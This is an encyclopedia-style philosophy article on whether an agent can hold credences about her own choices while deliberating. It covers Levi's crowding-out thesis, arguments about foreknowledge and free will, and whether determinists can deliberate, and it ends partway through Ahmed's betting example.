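# Self-Prediction and Whether Deliberation Crowds Out Prediction

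## The question, the basic notions and the two versions of the thesis

Decision theory is the study of how someone should choose when she is unsure what her choices will lead to. Decision theorists describe her beliefs with probabilities and her wants with numbers for how good each outcome would be. Most of what she is unsure about lies outside her control, such as the weather or what other people will do. But she may also be unsure what she herself will do, and since the 1970s philosophers have disagreed about whether she can have probabilities for that while she is still deciding.

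In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016), Alan Hájek describes a diner choosing between red and white wine. A friend who has often eaten with her may think it 70% likely that she will have red, and nobody finds that odd. The question is whether she can think so too while she is still choosing. Yang Liu and Huw Price (2019) use the same figure to state the general question in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*. Hájek answers yes. Wolfgang Spohn (1977), in *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model*, and Isaac Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, answer no. The dispute is usually named after Levi's slogan, "deliberation crowds out prediction".

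### Credences, bets and options

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. The usual way of measuring credences goes back to the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey, who proposed in 1926 to measure the strength of a belief by how far a person is prepared to act on it. He rejected the idea that this strength is the intensity of some feeling. He thought of ordinary life as full of small gambles, so that someone who walks to the station is betting that the train will run.

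Wlodek Rabinowicz explains in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002) how bets can measure credences. Suppose a bet costs C and pays S if a proposition A is true. The bet is fair for a person if she would be equally ready to buy or sell it at that price. Her betting rate for A is then C/S, and on this approach that rate is her credence in A. For example, if she would be equally ready to buy or sell, for 90, a bet that pays 200 if A is true, her credence in A is 90/200, or 0.45. Her expected net gain from buying the bet is then zero, because a 0.45 chance of gaining 110 balances a 0.55 chance of losing 90.

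The method makes three idealising assumptions. The highest price at which she would buy the bet must equal the lowest price at which she would sell it, and the rate must stay the same when the stakes change. The offer of the bet must also not change her opinion about A, though it might if she suspects that the bookmaker has information she lacks. The central question in Spohn's and Levi's betting arguments is whether this last assumption can ever hold when A is her own act.

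An option is an act that the agent takes to be open to her in the present choice. Levi adds that she must be sure her choice would take effect. If she doubts that the waiter will bring the right bottle, ordering red is an option for her but drinking red is not. Deliberation is the process of working out which option to take, and Hájek points out that someone who saw immediately which was best would have no deliberating to do. Simon Huttegger opens *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (2023) with Aristotle's remark that "we deliberate about things that are in our power and can be done". He observes that modern theorists have worked out the means-and-ends side of Aristotle's account in great detail but have paid much less attention to deliberation as a process that takes time. This neglect matters here because the disputed probabilities are those an agent has while deliberating.

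An act credence is an agent's credence that she will take a particular option she is now deliberating about. The crowding-out thesis is the claim that a deliberating agent does not, cannot or should not have act credences.

### Two models of choice

Suppose the kitchen will serve lamb or sole, depending on what came in from the market, and the diner's credence in lamb is 0.6. Her utilities, which measure how much she values each outcome, are 10 for red wine with lamb, 2 for red with sole, 4 for white with lamb and 8 for white with sole. An option's expected utility is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. For red that is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8, and for white it is 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 8 = 5.6. The standard rule is to take the option with the highest expected utility, so she should have red.

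In the statistician Leonard Savage's model of choice, lamb and sole are states, and the diner has probabilities for them. The four pairings of wine and food are consequences, and she has utilities for them. An act is a function from states to consequences, so "red" is the rule that takes lamb to red-with-lamb and sole to red-with-sole. Acts have expected utilities but no probabilities, so the model doesn't include the diner's credence that she will choose red, and the sums above didn't use it.

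Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965) drops the division between acts, states and consequences. All three are propositions, and the agent has a probability and a utility for every proposition except the contradictory one. "I have red" therefore has both, just as "the kitchen serves lamb" does. The value of an act depends on how probable each outcome is given that the agent does it, an approach philosophers call evidential decision theory. In a version of the story where the chef sees the wine orders first and cooks to suit them, the diner's credence in lamb is 0.9 if she has red and 0.2 if she has white. Red then has a value of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2, and white a value of 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 8 = 7.2.

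The textbook definition of the probability of lamb given red is the probability of lamb-and-red divided by the probability of red. If the diner has no probability for red, this ratio is undefined, and Jeffrey's theory seems to fail. Rabinowicz thinks the problem is less serious than it looks, because the theory's calculations use only the conditional probabilities. The diner might have those without having a probability for red, provided that one could fill in the missing probabilities consistently. Hájek would in any case treat conditional probabilities as basic rather than define them by the ratio. Jeffrey's original version of the theory is harder to defend, because it derives the agent's probabilities from her preferences among all propositions, including her own acts. By 1996 Jeffrey himself was willing to leave some propositions without probabilities.

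Levi accepts that the crowding-out thesis is compatible with Savage's theory and with a theory that uses only conditional probabilities, but he thinks it makes Jeffrey's own version unacceptable as a logic of decision. He reads Savage as restricting which propositions get probabilities and which get utilities in a given decision problem, not as sorting the world into acts, states and consequences. For example, "the diner has red" describes an act when she is choosing her wine, and a state when the waiter is choosing which glasses to lay.

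### The weak thesis and the strong thesis

Rabinowicz distinguishes two claims that go under Levi's slogan:

- **Weak thesis:** in a situation of choice, an agent does not assign the extreme probabilities, one or zero, to the options among which she is choosing.
- **Strong thesis:** while she is choosing, the agent does not assign those options probabilities of any kind, extreme or not.

A diner who, while deliberating, is 70% sure she will order red wine is a counterexample to the strong thesis but not to the weak one. Some versions of the weak thesis concern certainty or plain belief. According to others, the agent cannot know what she will choose before she has chosen.

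Levi has two complaints about the wording of the weak thesis. First, he says it is literally false, because the diner can be certain that she will have one of the wines on offer, and a prediction that covers all the options is harmless. Second, something with probability 0 can still be possible. If someone tosses a fair coin for ever, the probability is 0 that the proportion of heads will fail to settle towards one half, but it is still possible. The same can happen in a choice among infinitely many equally probable alternatives. Levi calls something a serious possibility for an agent if it is compatible with everything she fully believes, and a serious possibility can have probability 0. His weak thesis is therefore that a deliberating agent should regard each of her options as a serious possibility, which is a weaker demand than Rabinowicz's. The difference hardly matters with two wines,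 but Levi's betting argument depends on absolute certainty, which requires more than probability 1.

Levi restates the strong thesis to match. If water is added to the list, the diner has three options, and there are eight ways of saying which she might take, including "red", "red or water", "one of the three" and "none of them". Levi holds that she should give probability 1 to "one of the three" and probability 0 to "none of them". She should have no probability for any of the other six, whether exact or vague, such as somewhere between a half and four fifths.

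The ban covers only unconditional probabilities, so the diner may still have a credence that she will choose red if the main course turns out to be lamb. But it also rules out credences about some other events. In the example of the chef who cooks to suit the wine, suppose the diner's overall credence in lamb is 0.6. If x is her credence that she will have red, the probability calculus requires that 0.6 = 0.9x + 0.2(1 − x), so x is 4/7, or about 0.57. Her credence in lamb has therefore committed her to an act credence. Rabinowicz notes, with references to both Spohn and Levi, that the strong thesis therefore extends to every event that is probabilistically dependent on the agent's options. Until she has ordered, the diner can have no credence in lamb. Hájek finds this hard to accept. In his example he is choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, and he believes that his wife will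 worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. The strong thesis then implies that he can have no credence that she will worry. Hájek admits that defenders can accept this, but it makes the thesis much less modest than a claim about one's own will.

### Four readings of the strong thesis

"Does not assign" could mean several things, and what would refute the thesis depends on which of them its defender has in mind.

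The thesis could mean that act credences are impossible. Liu and Price show that this holds if credences are what Ramsey took them to be, dispositions to choose some gambles over others. If the diner is offered a bet on her having red while she is choosing, the bet just adds a reward for having red. Whether she takes it shows what she prefers, not how likely she thinks she is to have red. They add that the impossibility comes from the model. Suppose she carries a digital assistant that keeps running probabilities for everything she might do, and its figures count as hers wherever she has none of her own. The diner and the assistant together then form an agent with act credences. Anyone who calls act credences impossible for agents in general therefore has to say what an agent is.

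As Hájek states the thesis, you cannot rationally have credences about what you will do while you are deliberating about it. On this reading the diner can be 70% sure she will choose red, but she is making a mistake, much as she would be if her credences in rain and in no rain added up to more than 1. Finding people who report such credences would not count against this version of the thesis.

On a third reading, act credences are useless, which is closest to Levi's position in 2007. He objects to Rabinowicz's claim that he considers them incoherent. He says an agent could assign them while deliberating, but they would be "a useless epiphenomenon as far as deliberation is concerned". They become incoherent only under further assumptions, chiefly that credences fix betting rates and that the principles of rational choice sometimes exclude something the agent could do. Someone who gives up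 the second assumption can keep her act credences without contradiction. Levi is not prepared to give it up, so he still says that one *should* not have act credences of the kind that fix betting rates. Spohn's 1977 claim is partly about models, since he judges Jeffrey's model inadequate because it assigns probabilities to acts. But he also calls it absurd to suppose that someone has probabilities for things under his control, so Hájek counts him as a defender of the full thesis.

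Rabinowicz does not accept the thesis, but he offers a milder reading of it. Suppose that in the morning the diner has good evidence about her own habits and gives a probability of 0.7 to choosing red. In the evening she starts to deliberate. She has the same evidence and remembers how she arrived at 0.7, yet according to the strong thesis she no longer has that credence. Rabinowicz suggests that a defender could explain this by treating the mind as modular, with one part that forms beliefs and another that chooses. The part that forms beliefs still has the 0.7 credence, but the part that chooses has no access to it. Howard Sobel thought this was common sense in fashionable terms. He held that if we interrupt someone who is deliberating and ask what she thinks she will do, she will find that she already had an opinion. Price has since made a related proposal, on which act credences exist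 during deliberation but are "muted" and do not guide the decision. Hájek replies that muted credences are still credences, and he seems right that anyone who accepts Price's proposal has given up the claim that deliberators have no act credences.

### Whose choices, and when

Kant contrasted seeing an act as a natural event with causes and seeing it from the standpoint of freedom, and he applied the contrast to everyone's acts. The crowding-out thesis is narrower, since it concerns only the agent's own acts in the choice she is now making. Her friend may be 70% confident that she will order red, and she may have a similar credence about her friend's order. But the strong thesis also rules out some credences about other people. If she believes her twin will choose exactly as she does, she can have no credence about the twin's choice either.

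Levi treats an agent's own later choices like other people's, so in the morning the diner may have a probability for what she will order that night. Frederic Schick, who also defends the weak thesis, disagrees, arguing that she can already agonise over a choice she expects to face. Marion Ledwig (2005), in *The no probabilities for acts-principle*, argues for the narrower view that Spohn's ban is best understood as covering only acts the agent can perform now.

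### Who holds what

Rabinowicz lists G. L. S. Shackle, Carl Ginet, David Pears, Alvin Goldman, Jeffrey, Schick and Levi as supporters of various versions of the weak thesis. Jeffrey's original theory gives every act a probability, so his inclusion shows that one can hold the weak thesis and reject the strong one. Spohn and Levi are the main defenders of the strong thesis, and Hájek also names Itzhak Gilboa, Price and Jennie Louise. Hájek calls the strong thesis the DARC thesis, for "Deliberation Annihilates Reflexive Credences". He dislikes the word "prediction" because someone can have credences without predicting anything. For example, someone who gives each of a million lottery tickets one chance in a million has credences about the draw but hasn't predicted the winner.

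Rabinowicz, Hájek and James Joyce are on the other side, and Liu and Price count Arif Ahmed with them. Joyce takes an unusual position in *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?* (2007). He holds that deliberating agents are free to believe what they want about their own actions, and that a rational agent who is still deliberating may ignore any evidence she has about what she is likely to do. Even if the diner knows that she has ordered red on seven evenings out of ten, she need not let this settle what she believes about tonight.

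Liu and Price think that this second claim restates the crowding-out thesis. Joyce treats a certain state as a belief about one's own act, while Ramsey and Levi treat the same state as an intention, but both sides agree that it exists and comes in degrees. In a companion paper, *Heart of DARCness* (2019), Liu and Price defend the thesis on some familiar understandings of "credence", "deliberation" and "agent", and allow that it is trivially false if those words are understood broadly enough. They compare the disagreement to a dispute over whether an old airport arrivals board stops giving information while its flaps are turning, in which one side is thinking of a board with a second screen behind it.

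Some of the disagreement seems to be about more than words, though. Price has argued that while the diner is choosing, there is no evidence, from her point of view, about what she will choose. Hájek thinks that her past orders are evidence for her just as they are for her friend, and that she also has evidence her friend lacks, the slight pull towards red that only she can feel.

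## Whether one can know a decision before making it

The weak thesis is older than the argument over act credences. In the late 1950s and early 1960s, several philosophers held that nobody can know what she will decide until she has decided it, and some of them drew conclusions about free will. Stuart Hampshire and H. L. A. Hart defended a version in "Decision, Intention and Certainty" (1958). They accepted that people are often certain what they will do, but thought that with voluntary acts this certainty comes from deciding and not from evidence. On their view, if someone predicts her own act purely from her past behavior, as she might predict that she will fall asleep on the train, she implies that the act will not be fully voluntary.

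Carl Ginet built an argument about causes on a similar claim in "Can the Will Be Caused?" (1962):

1. Nobody can know what she will decide before she decides it.
2. If decisions had causes, a person could know what she will decide before she decides it.
3. Therefore decisions have no causes.

Ginet's claim that one cannot know a decision before making it is about the concept of deciding, not about a lack of information. He thought the point of deciding is to settle what one will do, so someone who already knows has nothing left to settle. Hunt (1997), in *Two Problems with Knowing the Future*, quotes his remark that if we believe someone already knows his future act, we refuse to regard anything he does "as having the point necessary to its being his deciding". The second premise is that a caused decision could be known in advance. The case for it is that causes work according to laws, so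 anyone who knew the laws and the causes, possibly including the decider herself, could calculate the decision.

Richard Taylor's "Deliberation and Foreknowledge" (1964) makes a parallel argument about deliberation. *Taylor's Deliberation Argument*, a teaching page by Lee (1999), sets it out in three premises: (1) people can deliberate about their own future acts; (2) nobody can deliberate about an act if advance knowledge of whether she will do it is possible; and (3) if determinism is true, so that the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens, such advance knowledge is possible. Taylor concluded that determinism is false. He defended the second premise by arguing that a person can learn what she is going to do only by inferring it or deciding it. On his view, if she has decided, her deliberation is over, and if she has inferred it, she is treating the act as one more fact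 about the world.

### A decision that experience foretells

Suppose an official who awards building contracts has refused all thirty bribes that contractors have offered her over twenty years. Tonight, when she needs the money, a contractor offers her a large one. She knows from experience that she will refuse. She still thinks about the sum, her daughter's school fees and the people who would live in a badly built block, and then she refuses. If she really knew and really deliberated, Ginet's first premise is false.

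She had refused all thirty earlier offers, which is better evidence than most people have for ordinary things they know about the future, such as that the shop will be open tomorrow. This counts against defending the premise by saying that she was very confident but didn't know. The defence works better for the version of the weak thesis about certainty. If being certain means ruling out every other possibility, her record doesn't make her certain, because this offer is larger than the others and she has never been so short of money.

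The other way is to say that she was only rehearsing the reasons for a decision she made years ago. That is true of some officials. If she resolved at the start of her career never to take a bribe and is now just applying the rule, she has nothing left to decide. But the story also works if she has refused each time after thinking about it, and what she does tonight still depends on her thinking. If she noticed while thinking that the money was a refund she was owed, she would take it. Her record is evidence about how she weighs such offers, so a prediction based on it assumes that she will weigh this one. She has inferred what she will do, but the inference depends on a deliberation she has not yet finished, so Taylor's two ways of knowing don't exclude her.

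Hieronymi (2026), in the draft paper *Prediction and Decision*, goes further, arguing that even certainty about what one will do is no obstacle to deciding to do it. She concentrates on "happy cases", in which people predict that they will do what they think they should do. Her main distinction is between outcomes that are certain and outcomes that the agent's decisions cannot affect. Someone with a genetic condition may have a 30% chance of developing a terminal illness, whatever she does. That outcome is uncertain, but it makes no sense for her to decide about it. The official's refusal, by contrast, may be certain, but it depends on her decision, so it would be absurd for her to sit back and wait for it to happen.

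Hieronymi considers the objection that the official may be certain only because she has already gone through her reasons and, in effect, made up her mind. Hieronymi grants that someone who predicts her choice by going over the reasons for it may end up making the choice, so she looks for a prediction with a different basis. Suppose a woman is wondering whether to adopt a child, and a close friend is sure that she will. The woman trusts her friend's judgement and believes it too, but she hasn't decided and doesn't yet see the reasons in the way her friend expects her to. As she comes to see them that way, her confidence in the prediction need not lapse, and if anything it grows.

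This case seems to me stronger than another of Hieronymi's, in which a man pays neuroscientists to make sure that he decides to go for a walk at 7:30 every morning. One cold morning he decides to stay on the couch, but remains confident that they will change his mind at 7:30. On Hieronymi's own account, a decision gives a person a view of what he will do, so until 7:30 the man has two conflicting views of what he will do, while the woman thinking about adoption has only one.

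A person who already knows what she will do may still have to decide to do it. Hansson (2017), in *Uncertainty and Control*, distinguishes uncertainty that comes from lack of knowledge from uncertainty that comes from not yet having used one's power to decide. The official may have none of the first kind and still have the second until she refuses. Hunt, following Alvin Goldman, similarly argues against Ginet that believing "I will refuse" and intending to refuse are different states, so she can have the belief and still have to form the intention.

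Hunt thinks Tomis Kapitan developed the best argument on the other side. According to Kapitan, an act is open to an agent, from her own point of view, only if her beliefs leave it undecided whether she will do it. If the official believes that she will refuse, her beliefs rule out her accepting, so accepting is no longer open to her and deliberation has no point. Hunt replies that there is no good reason to count the prediction among the beliefs that determine what is open. Her belief that she *will* not accept doesn't imply that she *cannot*. It is necessarily true that if she will refuse, she will refuse, but that doesn't make refusing necessary. Hunt suspects that the weak thesis gets much of its appeal from this mistake, which he compares to a soldier reasoning that he needn't keep his head down, because either there is a bullet with his name on it or there isn't.

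Levi's version of the weak thesis is close to Kapitan's, since it requires each option to be compatible with everything the agent fully believes. The disagreement therefore depends on what makes an option open. Full certainty closes the question if an option is open only when the agent's beliefs leave it undecided, but not if it is enough that the outcome depends on what she decides. The second account seems better to me because it explains why nobody deliberates about the genetic condition, even though the person's beliefs leave it undecided.

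### From causes to foreknowledge

Ginet's second premise is open to doubt even if the first is true. If a decision has causes, perhaps somebody could predict it. But Ginet needs the decider herself to be able to predict it, and learning the prediction may change what she does. Taylor's argument has a related gap, because the fact that somebody could have worked out what the official will do gives her no reason to stop deliberating if nobody has told her.

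*Fatalism and Deliberation* (1988) compares these arguments to an argument that scientific discoveries have no causes. According to that argument, if discoveries had causes, someone could predict them and would then know the result before its discovery, but nobody can discover what people already know. Few people would accept this conclusion. If someone predicted a discovery in full, there would be nothing left to discover, but that doesn't show that the discoveries nobody predicted had no causes.

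The brain scientist Donald MacKay thought that even a complete physical account of a person's brain would leave her choices open from her own point of view. MacKay (1960), in *Man as a Mechanism*, imagines a super-scientist who can calculate from someone's brain what will happen in it next. If he gives her a description of her breathing, reading it may change how she breathes, but he can allow for that and write a version that will be right once she has read it. MacKay thought this impossible for the part of the brain that takes in the description, because believing the description would change that part and make the description out of date. The description may be accurate while the scientist keeps it to himself, but she would be wrong to believe it. MacKay called a choice predicted this way "logically indeterminate" for the chooser. The Grice Club (2011), a philosophy blog, reports his test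 for whether a forecast is binding on the chooser, which is that she would be correct to believe it and in error to disbelieve it. MacKay thought that no forecast of a free choice could pass this test.

MacKay's argument is more convincing about brain states than about acts. A full description of the official's brain would have to include whether she believes the description, so whether it is accurate depends on whether she believes it. But the forecast "you will refuse the bribe" leaves out nearly all of that detail. If she would refuse whether or not she believed the forecast, she would be right to believe it and wrong to disbelieve it. His conclusion holds only for choices that depend on whether the chooser accepts the forecast.

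### Readers who try to prove the forecast wrong

Goldman's "Actions, Predictions, and Books of Life" (1968) describes a forecast that stays correct even though its subject reads it. In the extract in Futility Closet's *Future Perfect* (2012), Goldman finds an old library book that tells the story of his life. The entry for the present minute correctly describes him reading it and thinking how remarkable it is. He then looks up an entry eighteen minutes ahead, which reads "He is reading this sentence", and resolves to prove it wrong by not reading it then. He closes the book, drifts into memories and later opens it again. By then he misremembers the entry's time as 3:19, so at 3:21 he thinks he has already succeeded. He looks for the entry to make sure, and finds that it is for 3:21, so he is reading it exactly when the book predicted.

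Goldman argued that such a world is possible and would look much like ours, so ours may be determined too. The story also counts against MacKay, since whoever wrote the book has evidently allowed for the effect of Goldman reading it. But the prediction that Goldman tries to defeat comes true only because he gets the time wrong. An alert reader with a good memory would have left the book shut, and the prediction would have been false.

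In *Free Will* (Broadview Press, 2011), Fred Schmidlap reads his Book of Life to see which socks he will wear, then puts on a different pair. The Book of Life's author can try to allow for this, but Fred will still wear a different colour from the one it predicts. No Book of Life can be correct about Fred's socks if he reads it in advance. A forecast given to someone who likes to comply has the opposite problem, because more than one forecast may come true.

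Askell (2019), in *Does deliberation limit prediction?*, adds probabilities to the example. A machine predicts people's behaviour with 99% accuracy when they haven't seen its predictions. Bob is a rebel. If he sees a prediction that he will do something with a probability of at least 0.5, he doesn't do it, and if he sees a lower figure, he does. If the machine shows him a 0.7 probability that he will press a button, he won't press it, and if it shows 0.3, he will. Every figure it could show him is wrong by at least 0.5. The same problem arises if Bob makes the predictions himself.

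The argument has three assumptions that cannot all hold:

- **Prediction:** some process always predicts the outcome of any process accurately.
- **Rebellion:** some process, given a prediction of its own behaviour, always does something else.
- **Co-implementation:** someone can run the two together.

Askell compares the puzzle with others that have the same structure. Most people respond to the story of the time traveller who sets out to kill his own grandfather by denying Rebellion, since he cannot succeed. They respond to the halting problem, a result about computer programs, by denying Prediction. Denying Co-implementation would mean that the machine somehow breaks down whenever Bob is about to see its answer, which Askell finds unsatisfying. Askell thinks denying Rebellion is more defensible when Bob is predicting himself. If he cannot avoid forming an accurate prediction between deciding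 and acting, he will never get to defy it. In the original case, Askell is inclined to give up Prediction and accept that "deliberation limits prediction", meaning that if an agent is free to choose, we cannot always predict what she does, even with full information about her and the situation, and even if she leaves nothing to chance.

This is weaker than the crowding-out thesis because it allows that agents can often predict acts they are deliberating about, but stronger because it also covers other people's predictions. Bob's act is still predictable. A researcher behind glass who sees the 0.7 on the screen and knows Bob's rule can be sure that he will not press the button, and the machine could even print that forecast and seal it in an envelope. But nobody can show Bob a correct forecast while he still has time to defy it. This doesn't require free will, since it would be just as hard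 to give a correct forecast to a lamp wired to switch off when the forecast is "on" and on when it is "off".

Rummens and Cuypers (2009) argue in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability* that determinism guarantees that an observer outside the universe could in principle predict everything in it, but doesn't guarantee that a part of the universe could predict the rest. The researcher behind the glass is inside the universe but still succeeds, provided that Bob doesn't learn the forecast. So in cases like Bob's, the obstacle to prediction is telling the person the forecast.

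This limit also supports the weak thesis less than it may seem to, because it rules out a correct self-prediction only for a person who reacts to her own prediction by choosing the opposite. The official isn't a contrarian, and telling herself that she will refuse doesn't tempt her to accept.

### How much work a forecast takes

Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, gives a computational version of the claim that nobody knows her decision until she has thought it through. He considers only yes-or-no decisions, and assumes that deciders obey the laws of physics and that a computer could in principle simulate them. He starts from Alan Turing's proof that no program can tell, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually finish on that input. It follows that no general method can work out what every decider will decide, or whether she will ever reach a decision,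 even if the deciders are completely deterministic.

Real deciders don't have unlimited time, so Lloyd also proves a version with a deadline. Every decider has a number and gets T steps of computation to answer a question, with silence counting as No. Suppose some method could forecast any decider's answer to any question within the same limit. Lloyd uses it to construct a new decider, *g*, which is in effect Bob with the prediction machine built into his head. When *g* gets question *k*, it forecasts how decider *k* would answer that question and gives the opposite answer. Since the forecast fits within the limit, so does *g*, and *g* must have a number of its own. But when *g* gets the question with that number, it has to forecast its own answer and then give the opposite one, which is impossible. So no such method exists, and any general way of forecasting deciders must sometimes take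 longer than the deciders do.

Lloyd concludes that it is natural for us to feel that our decisions are undetermined, even if they aren't, and that the feeling doesn't require any randomness in the brain. That may well explain part of the feeling. His result also gives a further reason to doubt Ginet's second premise, because these deciders can be fully caused and still be unable, in general, to know their decisions in advance. But Lloyd goes further than the proof when he claims that anyone who wants to know a decision must put in at least as much effort as the decider. The theorem applies to methods that have to work for every decider and every question, and it limits the number of steps, not the time they take. A faster computer could take more steps than a brain and still finish first, and Lloyd himself describes a simulation that reaches your decision before you do. The official's friend,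 who only has to be right about one woman and one kind of offer, can predict the refusal with hardly any thought.

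## Whether someone who believes in determinism can deliberate

Peter van Inwagen, who thinks that free will and determinism are incompatible, imagined a man in a room with two doors. The man believes that one door is locked and the other isn't, but he has no idea which. According to Kapitan's *Deliberation and the Presumption of Open Alternatives* (1986), van Inwagen thought that the man cannot deliberate about which door to leave by. Kapitan adds that the man may still deliberate about which door to try.

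Van Inwagen's explanation was that a person cannot deliberate about an act unless she believes she can do it. *Closing the door on the belief in ability thesis* quotes his claim that all philosophers who have thought about deliberation agree on this. The belief doesn't have to be true. In van Inwagen's *Metaphysics* (2009), John is deliberating about whether to leave a room that he doesn't know is locked. He can't leave, so he lacks free will on this occasion, but he can still deliberate because he thinks he could leave.

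The argument against the deliberating determinist goes as follows:

1. Anyone who deliberates between two acts believes that she can do either.
2. If determinism is true, the past and the laws of nature leave only one possible future, so she can do only what she will in fact do.
3. So a determinist who deliberates believes both that she can do either act and that she can do only one of them.

Van Inwagen concluded that to reject free will is "to condemn oneself to a life of perpetual logical inconsistency".

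Many determinists would reject premise 2 because they are compatibilists, who think that people can do otherwise in the sense that matters even if determinism is true. Chevarie-Cossette (2020), in *Sceptical Deliberations*, points out that compatibilists can deliberate rationally even if compatibilism is false, because a false belief can be rational. He thinks the real question is about "leeway sceptics", who believe that nobody can ever do anything except what she does. The replies to van Inwagen matter most for these sceptics.

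### Open as far as she can tell

Kapitan describes a hiker who stops at a fork in the path. A companion asks whether he knows of anything that will cause him to take one branch. He says that he doesn't, and that as far as he can tell it is up to him. Kapitan thinks that deliberation needs no more openness than this. On his account, an agent regards an act as open if she takes two things for granted:

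- **Efficacy:** she would do it if and only if she chose to.
- **Epistemic openness:** nothing she believes settles whether she will do it.

A determinist can believe that the past has fixed whatever she will do without believing, of the left-hand path in particular, that the past has fixed her taking it. Similarly, someone can know that one lottery ticket will win without believing of any ticket that it is the winner. Kapitan suspects that his opponents have confused lacking a belief with believing the opposite. While the hiker deliberates, he doesn't believe that anything has settled his going left, but it doesn't follow that he believes nothing has.

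The man in van Inwagen's room meets the condition of epistemic openness, because for all he knows he will leave by either door. He fails the efficacy condition, because he believes that choosing one of the doors would not get him out. Chevarie-Cossette reports that Dana Nelkin and Derk Pereboom concede that epistemic openness alone cannot explain what is wrong with his deliberating. They and Randolph Clarke therefore rely on efficacy as well. Pereboom's version (2008) requires the agent to believe of each act that if her deliberation led her to judge it best, then under normal conditions she would do it on the basis of that deliberation. The phrase "on the basis of that deliberation" rules out cases like one Chevarie-Cossette imagines, in which an eccentric dean will give him a job if he deliberates about whether to accept it, although nobody has offered it to him. His deliberation would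 have an effect, but not because of any conclusion he reached.

Someone who is certain what she will do is in the opposite position to the man in the room. The official who knows she will refuse a bribe would accept it if she chose to, so she meets the efficacy condition and fails only the epistemic openness condition.

Kapitan has cases that seem to require both efficacy and epistemic openness. In one, a compulsive truth-teller knows that he cannot bring himself to lie to his best friend. He would lie if he chose to, yet he doesn't deliberate about it, and Kapitan explains this by saying that his beliefs already rule out his lying. But Pereboom's version of efficacy is enough to exclude him, because he doesn't believe that he would lie if he judged it best. Chevarie-Cossette suggests changing "judged best" to "chosen" to allow for choices between equally good options, but the truth-teller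 would then satisfy efficacy. It seems better to keep Pereboom's wording and add a separate clause for ties. Efficacy would then explain both the room and the truth-teller, and would still allow the official to deliberate.

### Serious possibility

*Varieties of Epistemic Freedom* groups Kapitan's account with Levi's because both explain a deliberator's apparent freedom by her ignorance. Levi's requirement, though, concerns only what the agent fully believes, so if the official believes that she will refuse but isn't absolutely certain, accepting is still a serious possibility for her. On Kapitan's account, that belief is enough to close the question.

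Kapitan's condition also concerns what the agent takes herself to believe at the time. His Mr Hawkins decides at 10 a.m. to take his son bowling at 3 p.m. Later he forgets, and at 2:44 he starts deliberating whether to play golf instead. At 2:45 his secretary reminds him, and he readily agrees that he is going bowling. Kapitan thinks that Hawkins believed all along that he would go bowling, but that golf still looked open to him. If this was a full belief in Levi's sense, golf was not a serious possibility, however open it looked.

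Both philosophers also require the agent to think that her choice would take effect, so they would say that the man in the room can choose to try the left-hand door but cannot choose to leave by it. Neither condition prevents a hiker who is 70% confident that he will go left from deliberating. Epistemic openness therefore supports the weak thesis but not the strong one.

### Blocked doors and blocked choices

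The disagreement is sharper when the agent believes that her choice itself, and not just its result, is already settled. Kapitan gives the example of Nadia, who is choosing among 32 flavours of ice cream. She believes an astrologer who told her that there is one flavour she is already bound not to choose, but she doesn't know which. On the view that deliberators must think their choices undetermined, Nadia cannot deliberate and has to go without ice cream. Kapitan finds this unreasonable, since Nadia is hungry, has likes and dislikes, and will get a flavour only by choosing one.

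Yishai Cohen proposes a counterexample in which the deliberator believes that whatever she does will result from deterministic manipulation. Caruso, in *On the Compatibility of Rational Deliberation and Determinism*, replies that she can still deliberate rationally. According to *Pereboom's Defense of Deliberation-Compatibilism* (2019), Pereboom cannot explain what separates the cases in which deliberating would be irrational from those in which he accepts that it is rational.

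Whether someone can deliberate while believing that her choice is determined may depend on whether she thinks the determining cause works through her reasoning. Suppose she believes that a device in her brain will stop her choosing one of two doors, however good her reasons for choosing it. Then she doesn't believe that judging that door best would lead her to use it, and the device is like a lock. But if manipulators instead shape which reasons she finds convincing, her judgement still leads to her act. Ordinary determinism is like the second case, because the past causes her act partly by causing her to reason as she does.

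Chevarie-Cossette has some sympathy with leeway scepticism but argues that sceptics have a problem. Someone who says "I shall swim this afternoon, though I cannot" has made a defective decision, because decisions are for planning and this plan is imaginary. He thinks it is almost as bad to decide to do one of two things while believing that one of them is impossible. Skye, a leeway sceptic, is choosing between a run and a swim. Once she decides to run, she can predict that she will run and infer that she can. But there is a gap between deciding and predicting, which is short in this case and may be much longer in others. If she promises to visit her mother in a fortnight and suspects that she won't, she must also suspect that she can't.

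Chevarie-Cossette argues effectively against requiring too much of deliberators. He thinks that James can choose between two streets without believing that either is clear, so long as he reasonably assumes that they are and doesn't believe otherwise. The case against Skye is weaker. She suspects that she cannot visit her mother only because she suspects that she will not, and not because she is ill or her train is cancelled. Deciding to go while suspecting that one won't is awkward for anybody, and Skye faces no further obstacle. Chevarie-Cossette replies that if "can" only means that she would go if she decided to, then leeway scepticism is false. That would be a reason for Skye to give up her scepticism, but it wouldn't stop a determinist from deliberating.

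### A bet on the distant past

Even if a determinist can deliberate, it is harder to say how she should compare her options. According to causal decision theory, an act's value depends on what it would bring about, holding fixed whatever the agent cannot influence. In *Causal decision theory and determinism*, Pruss (2010) argues from this idea that a convinced determinist cannot consistently deliberate. If the fixed facts include the whole past and the laws of nature, they already rule out one of her options. She may not know which, but her ignorance helps less when the amount she wins depends on which option the past ruled out.

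Arif Ahmed devised a case of this kind, and *Causal Decision Theory is false* sets it out in detail. Billy offers Suzie a choice of two bets on a proposition P. P is the proposition that the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, together with the laws of nature, settled that she would now take Bet 2. Suzie believes in determinism and also thinks that she is free to take either bet. Her winnings and losses are:

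| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| **Bet 1** | +$10 | −$1 |
| **Bet 2** | +$1 | −$10 |

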